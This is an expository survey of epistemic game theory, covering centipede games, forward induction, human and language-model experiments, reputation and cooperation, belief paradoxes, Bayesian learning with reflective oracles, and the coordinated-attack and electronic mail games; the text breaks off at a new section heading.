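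In *Knowledge, belief and counterfactual reasoning in games* (first published in 1996), Robert Stalnaker rejects the premise that an unexpected move leaves a player's expectations about the rest of the game unchanged. Pacuit and Roy illustrate his point with a three-move game in which the players have identical interests. Ann can stop at once, and each player gets 2. If she continues, Bob can stop, and each gets 1. If he also continues, Ann can either stop, for 0 each, or continue, for 3 each. Backward induction gives them 3 each.

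Suppose, however, that Ann expects Bob to stop. She then does better to stop at the first move and get 2. Both know that she would continue if play reached the last move. But given what she expects of Bob, continuing at the first move would be a mistake, and if she made it, Bob would think that she might make another by stopping at the last move. If he puts the chance of that above two thirds, he should stop, as she expects. Each would act rationally at every point, and this is common knowledge, yet they get 2 each.

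*Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction* (Halpern, 2000) shows that Aumann and Stalnaker are both right, because they mean different things by what a player would do if play reached a certain point. Halpern recovers the backward-induction outcome by adding the condition that, after a surprise, players may not start to consider a continuation possible if they had earlier ruled it out. Under this condition, Bob cannot start to worry about Ann's last move, whereas Stalnaker allows him to treat her first move as evidence about her last.

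### Believing in rationality for as long as possible

According to Pacuit and Roy, the dominant view by 2012 was the one Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2002) worked out in *Strong Belief and Forward Induction Reasoning*. A player strongly believes something if they are certain of it at the start and stay certain until the evidence contradicts it. After a surprise, Battigalli and Siniscalchi's players credit the other player with the most sophisticated reasoning that still fits what happened. Battigalli and Siniscalchi therefore reject a premise of Binmore's objection, that an unexpected move gives Bob reason to doubt Ann's rationality.

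They apply this to a four-move centipede whose payoffs have the same order as McKelvey and Palfrey's. A rational Bob takes at move 4. A rational Ann who believes that Bob is rational takes by move 3. If Bob believes this about Ann, he takes by move 2, and if Ann believes that he does, she takes at move 1. If she passes at move 1 instead, Bob has to give up only the last of these assumptions. He can still suppose that she is rational and believes he is too, but has underestimated how well he understands her. In that case she would take at move 3, so Bob takes at move 2. Ann foresees this and takes at move 1.

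Battigalli and Siniscalchi proved that this reasoning leads to the backward-induction outcome whenever players move one at a time and nobody is indifferent between two endings. It can still disagree with backward induction about what to do after a surprise. Reny devised a game with the same four moves and these payoffs:

| | Ann gets | Bob gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ann takes at move 1 | 3 | 0 |
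| Bob takes at move 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Ann takes at move 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Bob takes at move 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Nobody takes | 4 | 0 |

A rational Ann would give up a sure 3 only in the hope of getting 4, so if she passes at move 1, Bob should infer that she plans to pass again. He should then pass at move 2 and take 3 at move 4. By backward induction, however, he should take at move 2, because Ann would take at move 3. Ann takes at move 1 under both arguments, but if she did pass, Bob would have to choose between them.

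Battigalli and Siniscalchi acknowledge that their principle makes rather strong assumptions about how players revise their beliefs. It assumes that Bob never treats Ann's pass as a slip if he can find a clever reason for it. That seems right only if Ann rarely slips, and the rules of the game don't specify how often she does.

### How people play

McKelvey and Palfrey's players were students at Caltech and a nearby community college. Each played about ten games, each against a different anonymous opponent. Some sessions used the four-move game above, one used the same game with the stakes quadrupled, and others used a six-move version. Across all sessions, the first player took at the first move in 37 of 662 games, and neither player took in 23 games.

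In the 281 games with the payoffs above, 7% of players took at move 1. Of those who reached each later move, 38% took at move 2, 65% at move 3 and 75% at move 4. Against such opponents, Ann could earn a little over $1 on average by passing at move 1 and taking at move 3, instead of 40 cents by taking at once. Passing also paid better than taking, on average, at moves 2 and 3.

The quarter of players who passed at move 4 gave up $1.60, either by mistake or because they wanted the other player to have more. Doubts about the other player cannot explain their choice, since nobody moves after them. Level-k reasoning and quantal response can each explain some of the passing at earlier moves. *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment* (Cox and James, 2015) repeated the experiment and found that play moved towards the backward-induction outcome somewhat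 faster.

Chess players might behave differently, because they practise working out sequences of moves. In *Field Centipedes* (2009), Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij report that 69% of the highly ranked chess players they tested ended the game at the first move, as did every grandmaster. In their laboratory experiment, students who faced chess players came closer to the backward-induction outcome than students usually do. This suggests that many students could follow the argument but did not usually expect their opponents to.

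Steven Levitt, John List and Sally Sadoff found the opposite in *Checkmate* (2011). Chess players in their centipede games almost never took at the first move, and none of the 16 grandmasters did. The same players also played a game in which two people take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches 100 wins. A player can guarantee a win by leaving the total at any multiple of 10 and continuing to do so each turn. Finding this strategy requires backward induction but no beliefs about the opponent, because it works against anyone. Many of the chess players played this game correctly, but how well they did was not systematically related to how they played the centipede game. Passing is therefore poor evidence that a player cannot reason backwards. The two studies' results for grandmasters still conflict, and the difference in skill between grandmasters and students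 cannot explain that.

### Cooperation from doubt

McKelvey and Palfrey explain the early passing by supposing that a few players are altruists who always pass, which gives selfish players a reason to imitate them. Suppose one player in twenty is an altruist. A selfish Bob takes at move 4, so a selfish Ann should pass at move 3 only if there is at least one chance in seven that Bob is an altruist. If a selfish Bob never passed at move 2, Ann could conclude from a pass that Bob was an altruist, and she would pass too. A selfish Bob could then earn $3.20 by passing at move 2 and taking at move 4. If a selfish Bob always passed at move 2, Ann would still put the chance that he was an altruist at one in twenty after seeing him pass, so she would take.

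In equilibrium, selfish Bobs pass just often enough that one in seven of the Bobs who pass is an altruist. Altruists are 5% of all Bobs, so $7 \times 5\% = 35\%$ of Bobs pass at move 2. Even a selfish Ann therefore passes at move 1, since 35% is well above the one in seven she needs to make passing worthwhile. She does so whenever more than one player in 49 is an altruist. McKelvey and Palfrey's model, which also allowed for mistakes, needed about 5% altruists to fit their data.

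Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson found a similar effect in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1982). When both players know which round is last, backward induction leads them to defect from the first round on. The paper adds a small probability $\varepsilon$ that Bob is committed to tit for tat, meaning he cooperates in the first round and then copies Ann's previous move.

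The payoffs from the earlier prisoner's dilemma show why this matters. Imagine that a selfish Bob would always defect, and compare two plans for Ann over $n$ rounds:

| Ann's plan | Against tit for tat | Against a selfish Bob |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always defect | $n + 2$ | $n$ |
| Cooperate until Bob defects, and defect in the last round anyway | $2n + 1$ | $n - 1$ |

The second plan is better when $\varepsilon(n-1) > 1-\varepsilon$, that is, when $n > 1/\varepsilon$. If Bob has a 1% chance of being committed to tit for tat, Ann should try cooperating in any game of more than 100 rounds. A selfish Bob then earns more by imitating a tit-for-tat player until near the end than by defecting at the start. Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds in which anybody defects has an upper limit that depends on $\varepsilon$, not on the length of the game, so in a long enough game the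 players cooperate in almost every round.

Common knowledge of rationality would remove the doubt, and the players would then no longer cooperate. Ann's doubt also has to be of the right kind. If she suspects that Bob will cooperate whatever she does, she has no reason to cooperate, since she earns more by defecting. This is one case of Fudenberg and Maskin's result that the outcome depends on which kind of irrationality the players suspect.

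### Language models in games with a known end

*Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026) compared eight language models, run without step-by-step reasoning, with people in two six-move centipede games. At most moves, GPT-5.4 Nano, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 4 31B took almost every time, which is the choice that backward induction implies. However, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3.5 9B passed the comprehension test on the rules less than 23% of the time, so their choices are weak evidence that they reasoned backwards. GPT-5.1 always passed the move in the version where passing to the end led to an equal split, whereas its successor, GPT-5.4, took every time from the third move on. Predictions based on GPT-5.1's behaviour would therefore have been wrong about its successor within six months.

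Models differ more sharply in the prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) found that in ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round, more than half the time through round nine, and never in round ten. GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3% of the time in every round. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, compared with 10 to 20% for people.

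Affonso points out that Gemini's pattern is what Kreps and colleagues would predict of a selfish player protecting a reputation. A model that had simply learned that people defect in the last round would behave the same way. An experimenter could distinguish the two explanations by varying what the model believes about its opponent, since a player protecting a reputation has no reason to cooperate with someone who is certain to defect.

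### The Brandenburger–Keisler paradox

Battigalli and Siniscalchi's account requires a model that includes every belief the players could hold about each other. If the model contains no case in which a rational Ann passes, Bob must conclude from her pass that she is irrational, and strong belief in her rationality then doesn't restrict what he expects at move 3.

Brandenburger and Keisler (2006), in *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games*, proved that, in one natural sense, no model can include every belief that players might hold about each other. They define a player's assumption as the player's strongest belief, the one that implies all the others. Their paradox is the sentence "Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong."

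The sentence is easier to follow from the inside out. Let $W$ stand for "Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong", which is a statement about Ann. If Bob assumes $W$, then $W$ sums up everything he believes about her. In the full sentence, Ann believes that Bob assumes $W$.

Suppose $W$ is true, so Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong. She thinks his assumption is $W$, which correctly describes her own beliefs, so she must also think it is right, which is a contradiction. Suppose instead that $W$ is false, so Ann does not believe that Bob's assumption is wrong. She still thinks his assumption is $W$, which now describes her beliefs incorrectly, so she must think it is wrong. That makes $W$ true, which is again a contradiction. So no two people can have this combination of beliefs.

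This informal version relies on Ann knowing her own beliefs, but the formal proof uses only her beliefs about Bob and his about her. In the formal model, each player has a set of possible states, and each state specifies which of the other player's states that player considers possible. Bob believes a statement about Ann if it is true in all of her states that he considers possible. He assumes it if it is true in those states and no others. A model is complete for a language if each player can assume any statement in the language that is true of the other in at least one state.

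Brandenburger and Keisler proved that no model is complete for a language containing first-order logic, the ordinary logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some". Every model has a gap at one of six fairly simple statements, such as "Ann believes that Bob rules out nothing".

Complete models do exist under weaker requirements. One is that players can believe every possible statement, but need not be able to assume it. Another is that the model be complete for only one player. A third option is to remove "not" from the language. Battigalli and Siniscalchi's theorem still holds because their mathematical framework in effect restricts the language in which players form beliefs.

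Game theorists reason about players in ordinary logic, and Brandenburger and Keisler see no good reason why the players shouldn't be able to use it too. But players who can use it can think about statements that they cannot assume. Brandenburger and Keisler left open whether a more limited logic could express rationality and belief in rationality, have a complete model for every game, and still yield standard solutions such as backward induction.

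## Bayesian players who must learn each other's strategies

When Ann and Bob play the same game many times, each can learn the other's strategy instead of assuming in advance how the other thinks. Ann can list the strategies Bob might be using, give each a prior probability, and update those probabilities by Bayes' rule after every round. A strategy specifies what to do after every possible sequence of earlier moves, so it may itself include learning. In each round, Ann plays a best response to her current beliefs, taking later rounds into account. Bob does the same with a list of strategies for her, so each is trying to learn the behaviour of another learner.

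Learning is quick if Bob's real strategy is on Ann's list. Suppose that strategy never randomises and Ann gave it a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, so she gave at least that probability to the sequence of moves he will make. Each time she gives his actual next move a probability of one half or less, the probability of the sequence so far falls by at least half. Ten such rounds would bring it below 1 in 1,000, so there can be at most nine, however long the game lasts.

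### When learning leads to equilibrium

In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) studied infinitely repeated games in which players see every move and know their own payoffs but not necessarily anyone else's. They assumed that each player's prior has a grain of truth, meaning that it gives positive probability to the strategies the others really use. Such players eventually predict each other almost perfectly. Their play becomes almost indistinguishable from an ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, in which nobody could gain more than a small amount ε by switching strategy.

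Accurate prediction follows from a more general form of the counting argument above, which covers randomised strategies. Proving that play reaches equilibrium takes another step, because Ann learns only what Bob does, not what he would have done if she had moved differently. She may be cooperating because she thinks he would punish a defection forever, when in fact he would soon forgive it. We can replace Bob with a hypothetical player who makes the same moves as long as Ann keeps to her strategy, but who would react to a departure exactly as she expects. Her strategy is a best response to this hypothetical player. Replacing Ann in the same way gives a true equilibrium with the same visible play.

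Kalai and Lehrer's example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Let $g_t$ be the strategy that cooperates until either player has defected or round $t$ arrives, and defects from then on. Grim trigger is $g_\infty$. Each player believes the other is using one of these strategies and assigns each a positive probability.

Ann's best response is then always on the list. After any defection, every strategy on the list defects forever, so she should too, and before that she only has to decide when to defect first. With the payoffs used earlier (3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating against a defector), waiting one more round costs her 1 now, whatever Bob does. It gains her 2 in the next round if he cooperates in both rounds. If $\delta$ is the probability of another round and $P$ is the probability that Bob would cooperate in both,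 waiting pays when

$$2\delta P > 1.$$

Let $\delta$ be 0.9, so that she should wait whenever $P$ is above 0.56. If both players start 60% sure that the other is using grim trigger, each round of cooperation makes them surer, and they cooperate forever. Suppose instead that each is 90% sure that the other will start defecting in round 11. Each then does best to defect in round 10, and both do. Each is surprised by the other's defection in that round, but afterwards correctly predicts that the other will never cooperate again.

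Both outcomes are equilibria, and in both the players end up with accurate beliefs. Whether cooperation survives depends on the beliefs they started with.

### Why a longer list does not help

The example works only because the list of strategies is very short. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) points out that it fails once tit for tat is added. If Bob might be playing tit for tat, Ann may do well to cooperate again after a round of mutual defection. Neither tit for tat nor any $g_t$ ever does this, so her best response is no longer on Bob's list.

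Bob could add Ann's best response to his list of strategies she might play. But that changes his beliefs and therefore his own best response, which may no longer be on Ann's list. If she adds his new strategy, her best response changes again. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes this loop as the core of the grain-of-truth problem. Solving the problem requires a set of strategies that already contains the best responses of players who consider every strategy in the set possible.

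No prior can give every possible strategy a positive probability, because there are uncountably many. A prior can do this if it covers only the strategies that a computer program could carry out. But suppose Ann and Bob play matching pennies, with Ann trying to match Bob's coin. Whatever program she uses to predict him, another program could run hers and show the opposite of what it predicts. No program can therefore learn to predict all programs. If Ann did learn to predict them all, her strategy would not be a program, so Bob's prior over programs would not include it.

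Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 that the trouble goes beyond programs. In games like matching pennies, no set of strategies has all four of these properties:

- Players can learn to predict any strategy in the set.
- Simple changes to a strategy, such as swapping heads and tails throughout, give another strategy in the set.
- For every strategy that randomises, the set contains one that does not, and that only makes moves to which the first gives at least some fixed probability.
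- The set always contains a nearly best response to a player's beliefs.

Suppose a set of strategies had all four properties. It would contain a nearly best response for Ann, a version of it that never randomises, and a strategy for Bob that always shows the opposite side to that version. If Ann learned to predict this Bob, she would almost always match him. But in every round there would also be a fixed chance that she showed the other side, which is a contradiction. This argument doesn't apply to the prisoner's dilemma because defecting is dominant in a single round, so neither player has a reason to outguess the other in this way.

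Foster and Young went further in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001) by making players unsure of each other's payoffs. In their version of matching pennies, a small random amount is added to each payoff, and each player knows only the amounts added to their own. A player will randomise only if heads and tails are worth exactly the same to them. When the random amounts are drawn from a continuous range, the chance of an exact tie is zero, so both players make definite choices. If one player learned to predict the other's choices, the other would have a reason to change them. Foster and Young conclude that in some games perfectly rational players cannot learn to predict each other even approximately, whatever learning rule they use.

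### An oracle that can answer questions about itself

If Ann's program predicts Bob's by running it, and Bob's predicts Ann's the same way, neither ever finishes. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids this with an idealised oracle, a black box that gives a program answers it might not be able to compute. The best-known kind of oracle, which reports whether a given program will ever stop, doesn't help here because it can't in general predict programs that use the same oracle.

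A query to a reflective oracle consists of a program $M$ and a number $p$, and means "Does $M$ output 1 with probability greater than $p$?" $M$ may itself consult the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the true probability is above $p$ and no if it is below $p$. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

To see why the randomness matters, let $M$ be a program that queries the oracle on whether $M$ itself will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability $q$, then $M$ outputs 1 with probability $1-q$. When $q$ is below one half, $1-q$ is above one half, so the oracle should have answered yes every time. When $q$ is above one half, it should have answered no every time. Only $q = 1/2$ is consistent, because $M$ then outputs 1 with probability exactly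 one half, the one case where the oracle may randomise.

Matching pennies between two programs works the same way. Ann's program checks whether Bob's shows heads with probability greater than one half, and shows heads if so. Bob's program checks the same about Ann's, and shows tails if so. If Bob's program were more likely to show heads, Ann's would always show heads, and Bob's would then always show tails, which is a contradiction. Assuming that Bob's is more likely to show tails leads to a similar contradiction, so each program must show heads exactly half the time.

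In other games with two actions, a player can ask about a program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{1 + u_1 - u_0}{2},$$

where $u_1$ and $u_0$ are the expected payoffs of the two actions, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is above one half exactly when action 1 is better. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that the answers to all the players' queries are consistent if and only if the players' resulting strategies form a Nash equilibrium. They also proved that a reflective oracle exists, and that every equilibrium of a game corresponds to at least one. In a coordination game with one equilibrium at High and another at Low, some reflective oracles lead both players to choose High, and others lead both to choose Low. The theory does not determine which oracle the players will have, so the problem of equilibrium selection remains.

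### A set that contains its own best responses

Fallenstein and colleagues' players face each other once and have nothing to learn. Leike and colleagues extended the idea to players who learn, by fixing one reflective oracle and considering every program that can consult it, including all ordinary programs. (If a program never finishes choosing a move, the oracle fills in the missing probabilities.) This set is small enough for a prior to give every member a positive probability. A program with the oracle can also compute what a Bayesian with such a prior would predict, and find a best response to that prediction. That best response is therefore already in the set, so the prior gives it a positive probability.

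The construction avoids Nachbar's result because the set lacks the third property on the list. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) shows this by numbering all the programs and describing a strategy that, in round $t$, does the opposite of what the oracle predicts for program $t$. If program $t$ never randomises, the strategy contradicts it in round $t$, so no such program can stay within the moves that the strategy might make.

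Foster and Young's argument does not apply because it needs payoffs that can take any real value, whereas here a program must be able to compute the payoffs. The oracle can also fill in missing probabilities so that heads and tails are worth exactly the same. This way around the argument is rather fragile, because the players randomise only when the oracle's probabilities produce an exact tie, and Foster and Young's objection was that we should not expect exact ties.

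The 2016 paper stated that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem immediately applied to these players if they knew the game. Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of its three authors, found that it had neither constructed the necessary set of strategies nor proved the claim, and then did both. Their theorem covers any infinitely repeated game that a program can compute, and implies that short-sighted players of matching pennies come to show heads about half the time. They also corrected the earlier paper's claim that each player must know the others are Bayesian, since it is enough for each player's beliefs to cover the whole set of strategies.

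Bayesian players who don't know the game can fail to find better strategies, even if their beliefs contain a grain of truth. In an example from Leike and colleagues, Ann and Bob play matching pennies without knowing it. Ann, who wins when the coins match, repeats heads, heads, tails, while Bob always shows heads. She wins two rounds in three, although she could win them all by always showing heads. But each player is nearly certain that any departure from their pattern would mean never winning again, so neither tries one and learns otherwise.

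Both papers deal with this by having players explore. In Thompson sampling, a player picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, follows the best strategy for that hypothesis for a while, and then picks again. If all players do this, the probability that each is playing an ε-best response approaches 1 in any computable game. This holds even if the players don't know the rules or that other players exist.

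This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because it compares a player's strategy only with what that player could still achieve. Meulemans and colleagues point out that random exploration can do irreversible damage, and that every strategy is optimal once an agent can no longer affect anything. Players also never learn how the others would respond to moves that nobody makes.

### What the solution assumes

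All the players have to consult the same oracle. Suppose Ann and Bob play the High–Low game once, and both players would choose High under Ann's oracle but Low under Bob's. Each oracle correctly predicts programs that use it but mispredicts the other player, so Ann and Bob miscoordinate. Meulemans and colleagues describe the shared oracle as a form of "precomputed consistency". Wyeth and colleagues find the assumption hard to justify for people in general, but suggest that it may suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. The shared oracle therefore builds in much of what two strangers would have to learn about each other.

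Leike and colleagues proved that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that converge on its answers, although no program can compute a reflective oracle exactly. At stage $k$, their program considers the first $k$ queries, runs the programs in them for up to $k$ steps, and looks for answers, rounded to multiples of $2^{-k}$, that are consistent so far. If it finds none, it goes back and revises earlier answers. Every answer eventually settles, but nobody can tell when it has, so a player with a deadline doesn't know how far to trust the current guess.

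Learning can be slow even with a perfect oracle. A common choice of prior gives a program whose shortest description is $L$ bits long a probability of about $2^{-L}$. If the opponent runs such a program and never randomises, the argument at the start of this section shows only that Ann gives the actual move a probability of one half or less in at most about $L$ rounds. For a program whose shortest description is a million bits long, this bound is about a million rounds.

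The solution does not favour cooperation either. It guarantees convergence to some approximate equilibrium of the repeated game, and by the folk theorem there are many such equilibria, including permanent defection. The two players who each expected the other to defect in round 11 satisfied Kalai and Lehrer's conditions.

### Treating one's own choice as evidence

Meulemans and colleagues make the players uncertain about their own future actions as well as everyone else's. Each player predicts both using a single set of beliefs about the world, so it can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar players will do. Standard game theory excludes this by assuming that players choose independently.

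Their main example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two identical agents that care only about the current round, so the threat of later punishment has no effect. Neither knows that the other is a copy. Each gives probability $\alpha$ to that possibility, and otherwise assumes that the other's strategy is an independent draw from some prior. Let $m_k$ be the probability that a strategy drawn from this prior would defect $k$ times in a row against a defector. If both have defected $k$ times, the odds that the other is a copy are

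$$\frac{\alpha}{(1-\alpha)\,m_k},$$

because a copy needs only one draw to produce the run of defections, and two independent players need two. With the payoffs used here, an agent should cooperate once these odds are better than even. If $\alpha$ is one fifth, that happens when $m_k$ falls below one quarter. Both agents then start cooperating in the same round and never stop. But if more than a quarter of the prior is on strategies that would go on defecting forever, $m_k$ never falls that far, and neither do they.

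This leads to cooperation in a case where Kalai and Lehrer's players would always defect. The result again depends on the prior. Meulemans and colleagues argue for a high $\alpha$ on grounds of simplicity, since a world with two identical agents takes about half as long to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. That favours cooperation between copies but doesn't assure it between agents built differently. The copies must also accept that one agent's choice can be a reason to expect a matching choice from the other without causing it.

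Meulemans and colleagues adapted reflective oracles to give these agents a grain of truth, and also designed an alternative, the reflective universal inductor. The inductor answers questions about the agents' shared predictions directly, and ignores programs that never finish instead of filling in probabilities for them. But it requires all agents to have the same prior and lets them plan only a limited number of steps ahead. Both versions need a shared oracle that no program can compute exactly. Meulemans and colleagues expect that any practical approximation, such as a neural network, will probably lack a grain of truth, and they leave open how much of the benefit would remain.

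### The cost of finding an equilibrium

In a game played once, Fallenstein and colleagues' players reach a Nash equilibrium with a single query each, because the oracle does the difficult computation. Without an oracle, finding an equilibrium can take a lot of computation. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that the problem is PPAD-complete for games with three or more players, and Chen and Deng proved it in 2006 for two. Problems in the class PPAD always have a solution, but finding it may require following an enormously long path of steps to its end. A fast method for finding equilibria in all games would give a fast method for every problem in PPAD, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

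Players who want to cooperate may also care which equilibrium they find. A known algorithm finds an approximate equilibrium with nearly the highest total payoff in roughly $N^{\log N}$ steps, where $N$ is the number of actions. Braverman, Ko and Weinstein proved in 2015 that no algorithm could do much better if the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time, was true. In October 2026 an AI system at OpenAI refuted the hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow (2026) describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, and Anthropic posted a separate refutation by one of its Claude models. The 2015 result therefore no longer rules out a much faster algorithm.

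The refutation does not provide a faster way to find good equilibria, and a weaker bound may still hold. Ignoring smaller factors, Braverman, Ko and Weinstein translate a 3-SAT problem of size $m$ into a game with $N = 2^{\sqrt{m}}$ actions. If 3-SAT still takes $2^{m^c}$ steps for some $c$ below 1, finding a good equilibrium takes about $2^{(\log N)^{2c}}$ steps, which is more than any fixed power of $N$ if $c$ is above one half. The PPAD results do not depend on the hypothesis.

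Simpler learners avoid these calculations by adjusting their strategies a little at a time. *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) proved that when players respond to each other's current behaviour without using each other's payoffs, no such rule leads to equilibrium in every game. This result covers basic gradient-based learners, which keep changing their strategy in whatever direction raises their own payoff.

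Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues proved that in some games, no fixed rule for getting from the players' current strategies to their next ones reaches equilibrium from every starting point, even if the rule can use everyone's payoffs. Neither impossibility theorem covers Kalai and Lehrer's players, whose next move can depend on everything that has happened so far. Those players also start with an advantage that simple learners lack, since a grain of truth already connects each player's beliefs to what the others will do.

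## The electronic mail game: agreement over an unreliable channel

Kalai and Lehrer's players see every move, but agents who work apart often have to tell each other what has happened through a channel that sometimes loses messages. Jim Gray described this difficulty in 1978 as the coordinated-attack problem. According to Lehnherr and Rajsbaum (2026), in *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack*, it was the first problem in distributed computing to be proved unsolvable.

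Ann and Bob each command a division of an army, on hills on either side of an enemy camp. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture him. Neither will attack unless certain that the other will too.

Ann sends Bob the message "attack at dawn", and it arrives. Bob now knows the plan, but Ann doesn't know that he does, so she won't attack until she hears back. Bob sends a confirmation, which also arrives. Ann now knows that Bob knows, but Bob can't tell whether his confirmation reached her, so he waits for her to confirm it. Each message that arrives adds one level of knowledge, but the sender of the latest one doesn't know whether it arrived. Common knowledge requires every level, so no finite number of messages can produce it.

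*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) gives a short proof that no plan works. Suppose some plan guarantees a joint attack after a certain number of messages have arrived. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, and so would attack even if it hadn't. Since neither general ever attacks alone, the other must then attack without receiving it. The last message was therefore unnecessary. Repeating the argument removes every message, but without any messages Bob would never have heard of the plan.

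Halpern and Moses also proved, more generally, that if messages can always fail, nothing can become common knowledge that wouldn't have become common knowledge without any messages. Any plan that guarantees a simultaneous attack makes the attack common knowledge when it happens, so the only safe plan is never to attack. Even a weaker guarantee, that if one general attacks, the other eventually will, is impossible.

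### Rubinstein's game

In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein showed that two parties may fail to coordinate even if they would settle for good odds, as real generals would. In his game, two players' computers automatically confirm each other's e-mails until a message fails to arrive. Morris and Shin (1996) retell the game with the two generals in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*.

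Suppose the enemy is unprepared with probability 0.9, and only Ann finds out whether it is. If the enemy is unprepared, the payoffs are:

| | Bob attacks | Bob holds back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Ann attacks** | 1, 1 | −2, 0 |
| **Ann holds back** | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |

If the enemy is prepared, any general who attacks gets −2. A general who knows that the enemy is unprepared should attack if the probability that the other will attack is above two thirds.

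When the enemy is unprepared, Ann's computer sends a message to Bob's. Bob's computer confirms it, Ann's confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message fails to arrive with probability $\varepsilon$, and the exchange stops at the first failure. If $\varepsilon$ is 1%, an average of 99 messages arrive before one fails.

If Bob receives nothing, either the enemy is prepared or Ann's first message failed. The probability that the enemy is prepared is $0.1/(0.1 + 0.9\varepsilon)$, or about 92%, so he holds back.

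Now suppose Ann has sent her first message and received no confirmation. Either her message failed, which has probability $\varepsilon$, or it arrived and Bob's confirmation failed, which has probability $(1-\varepsilon)\varepsilon$. The probability that her own message failed is therefore

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\varepsilon} = \frac{1}{2-\varepsilon}.$$

This probability is always above one half, because Bob's message could fail only if hers had arrived. If her message failed, Bob holds back. Even if he would attack on receiving it, her expected payoff from attacking is $0.4975 \times 1 - 0.5025 \times 2 = -0.51$, so she holds back too.

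Next, suppose Bob has received one message and nothing since. He knows that the enemy is unprepared, but by the same calculation, his confirmation was probably lost. In that case Ann is holding back, so he holds back too. The same reasoning then applies to Ann after one confirmation, to Bob after two messages, and so on, so neither attacks however many messages arrive.

After a hundred messages, Ann and Bob know that the enemy is unprepared, know that they both know it, and so on for dozens of levels. If this were common knowledge, attacking together would be an equilibrium. Making the channel more reliable does not help, since the argument works for any $\varepsilon$ below 22% in this example. A less reliable channel might help, because above 22%, silence would be such weak evidence of a prepared enemy that Bob could attack without hearing anything.

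*Faulty Communication* shows that the result also holds with more realistic message timing and for larger groups whose members meet publicly but never all at once.

### High probability in place of knowledge

Suppose Ann sends one message and Bob's computer isn't set up to reply. Ann learns nothing from the silence, so she remains 99% sure that the message arrived. If Bob attacks whenever he receives it, attacking is worth $0.99 \times 1 - 0.01 \times 2 = 0.97$ to her. Bob knows that she attacks whenever the enemy is unprepared, so he attacks when the message arrives. They attack together 99% of the time when the enemy is unprepared. The automatic confirmations in Rubinstein's game cause the failure by making Ann doubt a message she would otherwise have trusted.

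The concept of common $p$-belief, which Dov Monderer and Dov Samet introduced in 1989, explains the difference. A group $p$-believes something if each member gives it a probability of at least $p$. An event is common $p$-belief if the group $p$-believes it, $p$-believes that the group $p$-believes it, and so on without end. This approximates common knowledge by keeping all the levels but requiring only probability $p$, rather than knowledge, at each one.

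Oyama (2015), in *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs*, gives an equivalent definition that avoids checking infinitely many levels. Call an event $p$-evident if, whenever it happens, everyone believes with probability at least $p$ that it has happened. A fact is common $p$-belief when some $p$-evident event that implies it has happened. With one message and no reply, the event "the message arrived" is $0.99$-evident, because when it happens Bob is certain of it and Ann is 99% sure. In Rubinstein's game, the event "at least $n$ messages arrived" is not even $0.5$-evident, because when exactly $n$ have arrived, the sender of the $n$th message has received no reply and thinks that message probably failed to arrive.

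Monderer and Samet's work implies that in a game with finitely many actions, a strict equilibrium (one where each player would lose by switching) remains an equilibrium when the payoffs are only common $p$-belief, for some $p$ below 1. For the generals, two thirds is high enough, but Ann then sometimes attacks alone. Never attacking is also still an equilibrium, so the generals need some reason to expect the better one.

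The condition about finitely many actions matters, as an example from Morris and Shin shows. Ann and Bob want to meet somewhere on a long street with an open-air bar at one end and a restaurant at the other. Both prefer to meet at the bar when it is dry and at the restaurant when it is wet. Ann sees the weather, and Bob sees a forecast that is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$. Each person's best choice is the probability-weighted average of the places where the other might be. If the places Bob goes after dry and wet forecasts are a distance $d$ apart, Ann's best choices for dry and wet weather are only $(1-2\varepsilon)d$ apart. Bob's best responses to those choices are closer together again, by the same factor. In equilibrium both distances must be zero, so they meet in the same place whatever the weather, even if the forecast is 99.9% accurate.

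### Clocks, announcements and mediators

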